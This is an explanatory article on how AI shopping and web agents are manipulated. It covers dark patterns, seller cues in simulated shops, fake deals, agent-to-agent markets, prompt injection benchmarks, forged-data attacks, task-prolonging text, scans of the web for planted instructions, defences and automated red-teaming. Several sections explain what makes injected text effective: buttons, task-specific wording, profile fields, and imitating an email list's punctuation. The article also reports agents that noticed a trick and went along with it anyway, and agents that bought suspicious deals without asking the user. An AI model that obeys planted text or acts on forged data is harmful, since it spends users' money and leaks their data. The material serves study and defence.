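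Both defences worked best against urgency and social proof, which are easy to see. They helped less when avoiding a pattern took several steps, even if the agent had recognised it. Some agents noted a trick and then rationalised going along with it.

In a small test with two scenarios, Ersoy and colleagues also found that detailed warnings worked better than vague ones. Step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular dark pattern cut susceptibility by about 32%, but left it at 43%. Few users could write such instructions, since they would have to know in advance which dark patterns the site would use.

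These tests also could not measure the harm the guardrail itself might do. Its advice about countdown timers is to pick any other item, so a shop could exploit it by putting a timer on the product it would rather not sell. Even an honest low-stock message might steer the agent away from the best choice. As with the car wash and the gift card, a proper test needs matched pages on which the cue is sometimes true. DECEPTICON's control pages remove the cue, so an agent that had learned to avoid every promoted product would look perfectly robust.

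### People as supervisors

Many agent products let the user watch and step in. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied whether this helps. They first tested six agents on 16 types of dark pattern. They told some of the agents that they could abandon a task, since people often leave manipulative sites, and had these agents give a reason for each action. The agents often did not notice the manipulation, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. When asked to subscribe to a content creator, one agent running on GPT-4o agreed to personalised advertising because it took this to be a required step.

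The researchers then had people supervise the best of these agents, with the power to stop it, override it or let it continue. Supervised agents avoided more dark patterns, but not all of them. Watching the agent narrowed people's attention and took mental effort, and the controls let them intervene only in limited ways.

Tang and colleagues also found that people tend to give in out of habit, while agents miss things that their procedures don't lead them to check. A human supervisor can make up for some of an agent's blind spots, but not those they share. In SusBench, people uncovered hidden information such as an extra fee only 18% of the time, and agents 8% to 15%. Several participants said they barely read pop-ups before dismissing them, so they would probably be poor at supervising an agent that does the same.

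## Sellers who shape what shopping agents choose from

A seller can influence a shopping agent through the many cues in product listings, without using a deceptive pop-up. In a typical purchase, the agent searches a shop's site and receives the results as a screenshot or a text list. A language model picks one product, and the agent puts it in the basket and pays. If the user asked only for "a good mousepad", the model has to choose based on price, star rating, number of reviews, position on the page and any tags the shop has added.

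On a real site it is hard to tell which cue an agent is following. Shops tend to put popular products near the top, and these products also collect more reviews, so an agent that buys the top product might be responding to its position, its reviews or its quality. In 2025 researchers built ACES, a simulated shop that avoids this problem by assigning the cues at random.

### What moves a sale in the ACES shop

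Each ACES page shows eight products from Amazon in two rows of four. Before each trial, a program shuffles the products and randomly changes their prices, ratings and review counts. It marks one to four of them "Sponsored". It gives one of the others an "Overall Pick" tag, the shop's own endorsement, and another a tag warning that few are left. Because the program assigns these cues at random, if products with a cue consistently sell more, the cue must be the cause.

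The researchers ran nearly 4,000 such trials with each of three models and fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of choice. It gives each product j a score Uⱼ, which adds up the effects of its cues and a constant for the product itself. The probability that the agent buys product j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [ exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈) ].

Raising a product's score by b multiplies its odds of selection, P/(1 − P), by exp(b). GPT-4.1's coefficient for star ratings was 8.3, so an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.83 to the score and multiplies the odds by about 2.29. For a product with a 10% market share, the odds rise from 1/9, or 0.111, to 0.255, which gives a share of 0.255/1.255, or 20.3%. A rise from 4.5 to 4.6 stars would therefore roughly double its sales.

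The same formula gives the other entries in this table, which all start from a 10% share.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cut by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Rating up by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
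| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Most of these preferences point in a sensible direction. The models favoured cheap, well-rated products and slightly disfavoured sponsored ones, though a sponsor on a real site may still gain if the fee also buys a better position. Favouring products the shop endorses is reasonable if the shop is honest, but it also gives the shop considerable power over what the models buy.

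Position bias is harder to defend against. With Claude and GPT-4.1, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. GPT-4.1 favoured the far-left column and Claude the two middle columns, so no single spot is best for every agent. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when they received a plain text list, where Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first entry and Gemini the third.

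The researchers did not give people the same test, so ACES cannot show whether agents are more biased than human shoppers. Newer models were generally better at easy choices. When eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 failed 15.1% of the time. But Claude Sonnet 4 failed more often than its predecessor, 28.7% of the time compared with 6.7%.

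#### A new model with new favourites

Agents often bought the same few products and ignored the rest. Deployed shopping assistants can be similarly uniform. When journalists asked several of them what to buy a mother for Christmas, the top suggestion was a cozy bathrobe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why do all the new shopping bots recommend the same gift* (2025). This uniformity helps an adversary, because a trick that works on one model may affect every shopper who uses it.

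However, the products an agent favours can change suddenly when its model is updated. During the ACES study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. With the same products on sale, a different brand of office lamp became the bestseller, and one fitness watch lost 25 points of market share. The preview version was slightly less likely to choose products in the top row, while the final version was more likely to choose them. Such changes make an adversary's knowledge outdated, but they also hurt honest sellers whose products have not changed.

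#### Rewriting the description

To find out what sellers could gain, the researchers picked one product in each category and had GPT-4.1 rewrite its description. They gave it the page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and told it not to invent anything. They then compared sales in 200 trials using the old description and 200 using the new one.

The average gain was 2.7 points of market share with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of cases showed no statistically significant change, so most of the benefit came from a few large gains. The largest gain with GPT-4.1 was 21.8 points, for a mousepad. The mousepad's new title gained 5.3 points with Claude and produced no statistically significant change with Gemini. Each seller had only one try, and no competitor responded.

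### Where marketing becomes exploitation

Honest marketing tells a buyer something true that matters to the choice. Exploitation either changes a cue without changing what the cue is supposed to indicate, as a fake review does, or relies on the buyer missing a fact that would change the decision. The mousepad falls between the two. Its old title already included the facts that it was non-slip, waterproof and made of imitation leather. The new title mostly put these facts in a better order, so it worked more like a nudge than new information. This does little harm if the mousepads are about equally good.

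Package size gives sellers more room to exploit agents. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* describes a working paper in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma had eight models buy coffee, requesting details such as price and weight one at a time. With a vaguely worded goal, the models found the lowest price per unit of weight in 89% of sessions when requests were free. That fell to 29% when each request had a simulated cost of $10, often because the models had not requested the weight. A precise goal raised the figure to 83% even with the cost.

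Skipping a detail that costs $10 to check makes sense when buying a bag of coffee. But a seller could exploit this by making the weight hard to find and advertising a low price for a small bag. The more precise instruction helped because it specified which detail mattered.

Some preferences that look arbitrary are reasonable. In the test described in Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, three Claude models received the same 20 products and a request that said only "coffee beans". Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews, while Opus 5 chose a medium roast 48 times out of 50 because it was the safest choice for an unknown drinker. A model has to choose somehow when the user states no preference, but a seller who learns how it chooses can design products to match.

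### The fake Christmas deal

A seller can do much better by faking the cues themselves. In November 2026, Slobodan Manic of the publication No Hacks sent nine models shopping for Christmas presents and put an obviously fake offer among the listings. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* republished his account.

Six kinds of present, including candles and air fryers, had ten invented listings each. Most listings had one distinguishing advantage, such as a higher rating, a lower price or a full refund. The fake had a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and cost about a fifth to a quarter of the usual price. A $6 candle, for example, appeared beside others at $24 to $40. Each model could search the listings, ask the user a question or buy.

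The fake was present in 3,240 of the 6,156 shopping trips. The models bought it on 1,202 of those 3,240 trips, or 37%.

| Company | Top model | Middle model | Fast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus, 0% | Claude Sonnet, 57% | Claude Haiku, 60% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, 16% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 50% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol, 22% | GPT-6.1 Terra, 48% | GPT-6 Luna, 39% |

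Claude Opus never bought the fake in 360 tries, but the other two Claude models bought it more often than any other model tested. On average, the top models bought it 13% of the time and the rest 49%. Greater capability seems to have helped here, unlike in the earlier tests of agents on dark patterns.

The user's request and the order of the listings both affected how often models bought the fake. They bought it on 19% of trips when the user stated no preference, 40% when the user wanted the very best and 53% when the user wanted the best value. They bought it 65% of the time when it came first in the list and 34% otherwise. On the trips without the fake, models chose the listing with 4.9 stars in 78% of purchases and the one with a genuinely lower price in 16%, and they chose the one with a crossed-out "was" price only once.

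Models described a deal as suspicious 315 times and bought the fake 137 of those times, or 43%. None of them asked the user about it. The 43% rate is slightly above the overall rate of 37%, though the comparison is rough because some models do not show their reasoning.

#### When a suspicious bargain is worth the risk

The fake product was the cheapest, best-rated and most-reviewed on the page. A shopper who believed all the numbers should have bought it, so the test is more a measure of how much models trust a listing than of how they weigh its price, rating and reviews.

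Some risk may be worth taking. Suppose a candle is worth $40 to the user and an ordinary one costs $30, for a gain of $10. If the $6 offer is genuine with probability p, its expected gain is 40p − 6 dollars, which is more than $10 whenever p is above 0.4. The $6 offer would therefore have the higher expected gain even if slightly more than half of such offers were frauds.

This changes if a fraud can cost more than the price of the candle. If a dishonest seller would also use the card details to take another $500, p would have to be above about 0.96. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* reports a test in which Perplexity's Comet browser bought an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart site and handed over financial details. The security researchers at Guardio had opened the site themselves before telling Comet to buy, but Comet went ahead with the purchase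 despite a wrong web address and a distorted logo.

Manic, a practitioner, tested six sets of products and one kind of fake, so repeating the test thousands of times makes the percentages look more general than they are. According to *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), a Russian report on the test, he ran the models through the service OpenRouter rather than the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps, which may have their own checks. The test also had no version in which an equally steep discount was genuine, so we cannot tell whether Opus recognised the fraud or would reject any price that low. The same question arose with the gift card in the car-wash tests.

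### Markets where agents deal with agents

A seller may also have an agent that answers questions and makes offers. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated such a market in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). Each customer's agent looked for a restaurant or a building contractor that could provide everything the customer wanted. It could search, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The customer's gain was the order's value minus its price, and an order that lacked anything the customer wanted was worth nothing.

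Customers' agents accepted whichever offer arrived first 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model in the contractor market, accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

Accepting the first offer is harmless if all the offers are equally good. But suppose three restaurants can provide the same meal, at prices that fall randomly and evenly between $8 and $12. The first offer costs $10 on average and the cheapest of the three costs $9, so the customer loses $1 on average by not waiting. If the most expensive restaurant knows the agent's rule and buys a faster system so that it always replies first, the customer pays $11 on average and the loss doubles to $2.

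Some evidence suggests that the agents did lose by choosing badly. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents received more poor offers early on and accepted them, but did not isolate this cause.

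They also let some businesses lie in their descriptions, for example by claiming false awards, inventing satisfied customers or spreading fear about competitors. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models sent more business to the businesses that lied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the lies, but in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time, which would make it easy for a seller to exploit by making the first offer.

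The contrast with the fake Christmas deal suggests that boasts in a description influence some models less than numbers in a rating field do. That would be sensible if shops verified their ratings. But the two tests used different models and products, so a direct comparison would require putting the same false claim in both places.

### Steering through the choice of question

A shop that runs its own assistant can influence a purchase without changing any listing by choosing what to ask the customer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated customers who each had fixed hidden preferences between two products. One model asked a question, and the customer answered truthfully. A separate model then recommended a product without knowing which one was sponsored.

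In one example, headphones A cost $103 and headphones B cost $114. B is much more comfortable, A is much better on another feature, and their batteries are equally good. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A customer who cares most about that other feature may still answer "comfort", because comfort matters more to him than battery life. The recommender then suggests B, which is worth 0.525 to him on Li's scale, although A is worth 0.760.

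Across 40 cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions. The rate was the same when the questioner knew that the platform would benefit but had instructions to stay helpful. When the instructions were to leave out the competitor's main strength, the rate rose to 70%, and 12 of the 40 customers ended up worse off and none better off.

A simple statistical program that recommended products from the same answers was misled just as often, so the recommender failed because nobody had asked for the information it needed, not because it reasoned badly. Li stresses that the harmful instruction was deliberate and the customers were artificial, so the result shows that this kind of steering is possible, not that shops do it.

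Li summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose e-books, some of them sponsored. People chose sponsored books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books were only placed favourably in search results. Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, and there was no significant drop in how much they valued their choice. The chatbot may have mostly steered them between books they liked about equally, though a test with only a dollar at stake would miss small losses.

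### Customers who exploit the seller

Buyers can also exploit an agent that sells. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic had a Claude agent nicknamed Claudius run a small office shop. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered messages from customers, who talked it into discounts and giveaways. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* reports that one run ended with Claudius more than $1,000 in the red. An assistant's habit of saying yes is useful when users want help, but customers can exploit it to get lower prices.

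In a later phase, Anthropic used newer models, made Claudius check costs before quoting a price, and added a second agent to act as chief executive. The business improved, though people could still persuade the agents to make some bad deals. Checking costs gives the seller information that a customer's claims cannot change, but a supervisor built on a similar model may be as easy to persuade as the agent it supervises.

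Anthropic next had Claude agents represent both buyers and sellers in *Project Deal*, where they traded belongings for 69 employees who each received a $100 budget. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to PYMNTS, although one bought a snowboard identical to the one its employee already had.

Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the people with weaker agents got worse deals without noticing. A person who sees only the final price can't easily tell what a better negotiator would have paid.

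## Planted text and forged data in what agents read

Prompt injection means planting text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, besides lying about a product, a dishonest seller can add instructions for shopping agents to the listing, hoping an agent will take them for orders from its user. The text may sit in a web page, an email or a shared file until an agent opens it. The adversary only needs somewhere to write that the agent will read, such as a product review or a calendar invitation, and doesn't need access to the agent itself.

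### How a model judges which text has authority

An agent's language model receives a single sequence of text containing the developer's rules, the user's request and everything the agent has fetched so far. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, which keeps code apart from the data it processes. Developers put markers around each part of an agent's text, but nothing forces the model to respect them. It has to infer which parts to follow from their position, format and wording.

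Judging an instruction by its wording works well in typical conditions, because text that reads like an official instruction usually comes from someone entitled to give one. An agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document, since a user may ask it to install a program by following the guide on the maker's site. The agent should decide based on who wrote the text and whether the user wanted it to follow that text, because the wording is only a cue to these things and an adversary can copy it.

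Write M for the model, I for its instructions, T for data that the agent's tools vouch for (such as an email's sender) and U for data that outsiders can write (such as the email's body). An adversary adds some text a to U. In the notation of Choi and colleagues, slightly simplified, the injection succeeds when

M(I, T, U + a) ≈ M(I + a, T, U).

The model then responds almost as if the planted text had been among its instructions.

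### How often planted text diverts web agents

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested six models on working copies of Gmail, Amazon, LinkedIn and three other popular sites. The agents had 18 ordinary tasks, such as finding the room number for an event. The researchers planted text in fields that any user could edit. The text urged the agent to press a button or follow a link, and an attack counted as a success if the agent did so and landed on an outside site.

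Each of the 35 planted texts combined one of seven principles of persuasion, such as an appeal to authority, with one of five known ways to manipulate language models. Testing every text on 18 tasks with six models took 3,780 runs, and the text diverted the agent in 948 of them (25%).

| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Runs diverted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
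| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

GPT-5 did best at the tasks and was the hardest to divert, whereas being more capable did little to protect agents from dark patterns. Llama's low rate may only mean that it often got stuck first, as weak agents did in the TrickyArena tests. All six models date from 2025, so the percentages probably don't describe current models.

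#### What raised the rates

Whether the planted text appeared as a button or a link mattered more than the argument it made. Buttons accounted for 735 of the 948 successes and links for the other 213. Differences between tasks could have affected those totals, so Korgul and colleagues also tested the same 35 texts in both forms on one email task. Buttons diverted Gemini 2.5 Flash 66% of the time and links 9%. For GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the figures were 46% and 6%.

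Mentioning the user's task also made the planted text more effective. The researchers changed at most a fifth of the text, for example by replacing a general phrase about viewing content with one about viewing the event. The average diversion rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task. The relative increases look large partly because both tasks started well below the overall average, and GPT-5 went only from one diversion to two across 70 runs of each kind. Still, an adversary can often guess what an agent is doing on a page, since most agents that open a calendar entry, for example, are there to read its details.

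The location of the planted text had the largest effect. On the copy of LinkedIn, agents had to find out where a job candidate was allowed to work. Text planted in the candidate's "About" section diverted three open-weight models in 52% of runs, and in 59% when the user told the agent to look there. Similar text in a random post diverted them in at most 4% of runs.

The choice of argument made a smaller difference. Each principle of persuasion appeared in 540 runs. Based on the published counts, appeals to what other people do worked in 32% of their runs and appeals to a shared identity in 18%. The best-known manipulation method, ordering the model to disregard its earlier instructions, was the weakest. It worked about 15% of the time, half as often as the strongest. Developers may have trained their models against it because it is so well known.

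An adversary can also develop attacks on one model and use them against another. On average, 82.5% of the attacks that diverted GPT-5 also diverted each of the other models, compared with only 39.1% of those that diverted DeepSeek-R1. An adversary who doesn't know which model a victim uses would therefore do better to develop attacks against the most robust one.

A click is only the first step of an attack, but after it the adversary controls everything the agent reads. Some real sites make visitors accept terms before they continue, so clicking a button beneath such a notice is not always a mistake. The benchmark has no genuine notices for comparison.

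### Six kinds of trap

Planted instructions are only one way to exploit an agent through what it reads. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts these attacks into six classes by which part of an agent's work they target. The evidence is much stronger for some classes than for others.

| Class | Target | Evidence that the paper cites | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
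| Content injection | What the agent perceives | Text hidden in a page's code changed 15–29% of summaries, depending on the model | Measured |
| Semantic manipulation | Its reasoning | Slanted wording shifts models' answers; stories about a model's character may shape how it behaves | Wording measured, stories conjecture |
| Cognitive state | Its memory and reference sources | Poisoned memories steered agents in over 80% of tests | Measured |
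| Behavioural control | Its actions | Planted text made five agents leak private data in over 80% of attempts | Measured |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | The 2010 "Flash Crash" in US shares; pricing programs that learned to keep prices high | Mostly conjecture |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising | An incident report in which a summariser passed on ransomware commands as a repair | Mostly conjecture |

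The percentages come from separate studies that define success differently, so they cannot be used to rank the classes. For example, in one benchmark that Franklin and colleagues cite, planted text partly took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but attackers achieved their full goal far less often.

The paper calls the last two classes of attack "more theoretical". According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Matija Franklin wrote on X that the attacks aren't theoretical and that every type has a documented demonstration. The paper's description seems closer to the truth. The Flash Crash shows that automated traders can amplify one large sale, but nobody planted a false signal to cause it.

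The systemic class still deserves attention, because it relies on many agents reacting the same way, and the shopping agents in ACES often bought the same few products. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) turns four of the classes into runnable tests, including one for agents that collude without communicating, and assigns the other two to existing categories of attack.

### Forged data

Choi and colleagues studied an attack that corrupts the facts an agent relies on without changing the task its user gave it. Suppose a user asks an agent to act on the latest message from Alice. The email program gives the agent a list of emails, with punctuation separating each sender from each message. A stranger can send an email whose body imitates that punctuation, so that part of it looks like a second email, from Alice. The agent then carries out the user's request using a message Alice never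 wrote.

In the earlier notation, the forgery succeeds when

M(I, T, U + a) ≈ M(I, T + a, U).

In this attack, the planted text imitates trusted data from the tools instead of an instruction. A conventional program would be safe because it parses punctuation by strict rules and would treat the imitation as part of the message. But a language model infers structure from appearance, and Choi and colleagues found that even inexact imitations often mislead it.

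Their tests covered six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Forgeries succeeded 31% to 43% of the time in a common data format and 33% to 100% of the time in web pages. The researchers then tried agents with defences built to stop prompt injection. Planted instructions worked against these agents at most 0.7% of the time, but forged data still worked up to 50% of the time.

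The team also demonstrated the attack on products in use. A planted review made browser agents press "Buy Now" while trying to open the rest of a review. A comment on the code-sharing site GitHub appeared to come from a project's maintainer, and coding agents prepared to run the command it contained. A forged record of a safety check led coding agents to accept code that nobody had reviewed.

Most of these products ask the user before they do anything risky, but according to The Hacker News, this helps less than one would hope. The browser's request shows only that the agent is trying to click something. The coding agents' explanations describe a sensible, normal step but are based on false facts, so a supervisor who checks the reasoning will find nothing wrong with it.

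To carry out the attack, the adversary must know how the agent arranges its data. This is easy to discover for open-source agents and harder for those that run on a company's servers. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that his team nevertheless got models from all three companies to reveal the arrangement. The companies accepted the findings, but he had not heard of any fix. There were no public reports of anyone using the attack outside research.

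An adversary may not need to forge a record. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a more secure design for agents, gives the example of a payment to an account number that an attacker chose. The agent can carry out every step its user intended and still send the money to the wrong account. The false ratings in the fake Christmas offer worked in a similar way.

### Text that keeps an agent working

Some planted text is meant to prolong an agent's work rather than to change its answer or compromise the user's data. An agent usually decides when a task is finished based on everything it has read. Text on a page that suggests the work is incomplete can therefore keep the agent searching and checking, and its owner pays for the extra work.

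In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested ten versions of this idea on eight models, using 60 tasks from a standard collection of research questions. They ran each version of each task five times per model. With fixed strategies, the agents took an average of 2.33 times as many steps as usual. When they first probed each agent's habits and fitted the text to them, the average rose to 3.57 times and the worst case to 25.

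Tasks with an answer the agent could check, such as a calculation, held up better than open-ended ones, probably because a checkable answer gives the agent evidence that it has finished, and the planted text cannot alter that evidence. The agents worked with simulated tools whose results another program generated, so the exact multiples may not carry over to real websites.

A step limit would cap the cost, but it would also cut off some long tasks that are going well, and it wouldn't get the user's work done. In the tests by Korgul and colleagues, agents reached a 35-step limit in 639 runs after encountering the planted text, although some of the weaker agents would probably have reached it anyway.

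### What people have planted on the web

Laboratory rates don't show how often agents encounter planted text. Google searched for it in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. Google used a program to find typical phrases and the language model Gemini to assess whether each was out of place on its page, and then people reviewed what was left.

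Most of the planted text was mild. Some authors asked visiting assistants to adopt a silly tone, others asked for extra context in summaries, and many told AI systems to stay away. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them. A few pages were designed to steal data, and several contained commands to delete a visitor's files, but these looked like experiments or pranks and used none of the advanced methods in published research.

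Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gave no counts, so the rise could amount to very few pages. The scan probably understated the problem because it left out most social media and could find only text that used familiar phrases. A search like this would probably also miss forged data, which contains no telltale instructions.

The security company Forcepoint published a similar study. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two studies and notes that neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several sites, which its researchers took as a sign of organised tools.

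By July 2026 there were clearer cases of attempted fraud. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as software documentation and told visiting agents, partly in hidden text, that they had to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler, which sells security products, built an agent that could browse and pay without a spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a closed test. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

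No agent outside the test is known to have paid. The site also accepted cryptocurrency, and SC Media reports that the owner's account had received money, but never a payment that matched the site's low price. Amit Banker of Zscaler suspects that the price was set low to stay within agents' spending limits and below the sums that trigger fraud alerts. If so, a spending limit would reduce each victim's loss without stopping the fraud.

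Zscaler's second case was a copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text described the copy as the official site. The researchers asked the same 26 models which addresses were trustworthy.

| What the model received | Models that trusted the fake |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the genuine one | None |
| The fake site and other sources, but not the genuine site | GPT-5.4 |
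| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Even without a genuine reference, 25 of the 26 models got it right, so the differences between the rows are too small to show how much a reference helps. The result does suggest that most models could recognise this fairly crude fake from its content or address.

### Defences and what they leave open

#### Spotting planted instructions

Developers can train a model on examples of planted instructions so that it learns to ignore them, or have a separate filter check each page first. Both defenses work well against familiar attacks, which may be one reason the crudest attack did worst in tests by Korgul and colleagues. Neither addresses forged data, which contains no instruction to detect.

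Filters also produce false alarms. Google found that most of the pages its search first picked out were harmless, and many were articles about prompt injection. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains a malicious instruction, and a filter catches 99% of these pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. For every 10,000 pages, it would flag about one malicious page and ten harmless ones. An agent that refused to read any flagged page would be safer but would fail some honest requests, including requests to learn about prompt injection.

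#### Separating data from instructions

Another approach is to build the separation into the agent. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) lists two partial versions. Spotlighting marks outside text to show the model where it came from, and StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of a structured prompt. Both still depend on the model to keep instructions and data separate.

A stricter design makes the agent settle its plan before it reads anything from outside, then tracks where each piece of data came from. Planted instructions can then no longer add steps to the plan. An attacker can still corrupt a value that the plan uses, such as the account number in a payment, unless the system also restricts which sources may supply that value. Tool descriptions are another gap, because the agent reads them while planning. *SPA* points out that a malicious description can lead the agent to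 choose the wrong tool before it opens any page.

Choi and colleagues' results show that stricter separation can currently make agents less useful. One defence that tracked the origin of all data stopped every forgery, but the agents then finished only about a third of their ordinary tasks. Adding a short random tag that an outsider can't guess to the names of data fields kept the agents useful and cut the success rate of forgeries from about 49% to 29%. That is a modest gain against an adversary who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of two succeeds is 1 − 0.71², or about 50%, which is roughly the success rate of a single attempt without the tags.

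Random labels worked better for buttons. OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted the false click because it gives each page element an unpredictable identifier, while the vulnerable browser agents numbered the elements in order. These identifiers keep the agent from pressing the wrong button by mistake, but an attacker can still use the page to persuade it to press a button it has identified correctly.

#### Checking against a trusted reference

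An agent can also compare what it reads with a source that the adversary cannot edit. For example, before paying an invoice, it could look up the account number in the user's own records. This can work against both planted instructions and forged data because it does not depend on how convincing the text looks.

It is hard to find a reference that deserves trust. Zscaler's researchers supplied the genuine DeBank site, but an agent on its own would probably search for it, and both fraudulent sites used tricks to rank higher in search results. Records don't help with a first payment to a new supplier either. For many other questions, such as which of two unfamiliar restaurants serves better food, there may be no authoritative source, and the agent has to rely on strangers' reviews.

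## Searching for exploitable rules automatically

Random labels and fixed plans protect an agent only until somebody finds a way around them, so developers try to find one first. Red-teaming is the search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. People can do this by hand, but a program can try many more cases. Developers increasingly train one model to find another's weaknesses.

### What a search has to specify

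A red-teaming search depends on four choices:

- What may vary. The search might change the pixels of a picture, the text of one email or the positions of players on a field. This is the set C(x) from the first section.
- How to score a failure. A graded score, such as points lost, helps more than a pass or fail, because it shows which unsuccessful attempts came closest.
- Which cases to exclude. A maze with no way out defeats every agent, so failing there says nothing about an agent's rules.
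- Whether the search adapts. It can replay a fixed list of old attacks or adjust its attacks to the system and its defences.

Fixed lists of attacks make defences look much better than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, including Spotlighting and StruQ. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

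Scoring can also go wrong because the grader is often another language model. A search that maximises the grader's score will find the grader's mistakes as well as the target's, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

Some researchers deliberately include cases that no planner could solve. In *Adversarial Planning*, Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022) deleted actions available to a planning program, such as a move between two squares of a maze. With D* Lite, a common route planner, deleting one action increased the route's cost or blocked it in 66.9% of randomly chosen cases on a 15-by-15 maze. They counted blocked routes as successes, which makes sense for an adversary who wants to stop a delivery. Someone who wants to improve the planner would exclude them, because no planner could find a route in those cases.

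### Gradient search and reinforcement learning

A gradient search uses the network's weights to find which changes to the input raise its error, as the attacks on image classifiers did. It works well on images because a pixel can change by a tiny amount, but text can only change by whole tokens. One well-known method for text takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to improve a 20-token ending. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text.

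A gradient search moves in small steps, so it tends to miss failures that require a large, meaningful change. It can also fail against a network whose gradients are uninformative, even when harmful inputs are nearby.

An attacker using reinforcement learning doesn't need the target model's weights, only a score for each attempt. More access still helps, as it did for the adversary that ran KataGo's network to predict its moves. Nasr and colleagues had a language model propose attacks and adjusted the attacking model's weights according to how well each attack worked. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the company's browser agent.

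An attacker learns nothing if every attempt scores zero, which is why the KataGo adversary began by training against weak early versions of KataGo. An attacker also tends to stop exploring once something works, so it may produce many versions of one attack and miss an unrelated weakness.

### Keeping the best failure of each kind

Quality-diversity search can avoid this repetition. It sorts cases into kinds and keeps the most damaging case of each, so one severe failure can't displace failures of other kinds.

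Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used this approach on TiZero, a program that had trained for 45 days to play a football video game. Their method, MADRID, looks for starting positions from which TiZero plays badly. They divided the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and compared TiZero with 51 other programs: 48 earlier versions of itself and three simple bots. This gives 160 × 51 = 8,160 slots, each of which holds one starting position. After filling some slots at random, MADRID repeats these steps:

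1. Pick a stored position and the comparison program that goes with it.
2. Move the ball and the players by small random amounts.
3. From the new position, play the comparison program against TiZero, and TiZero against itself, four times each. A goal counts as 1 and a conceded goal as −1.
4. Subtract TiZero's average result from the comparison program's.
5. Store the new position if its slot is empty or holds a smaller difference.

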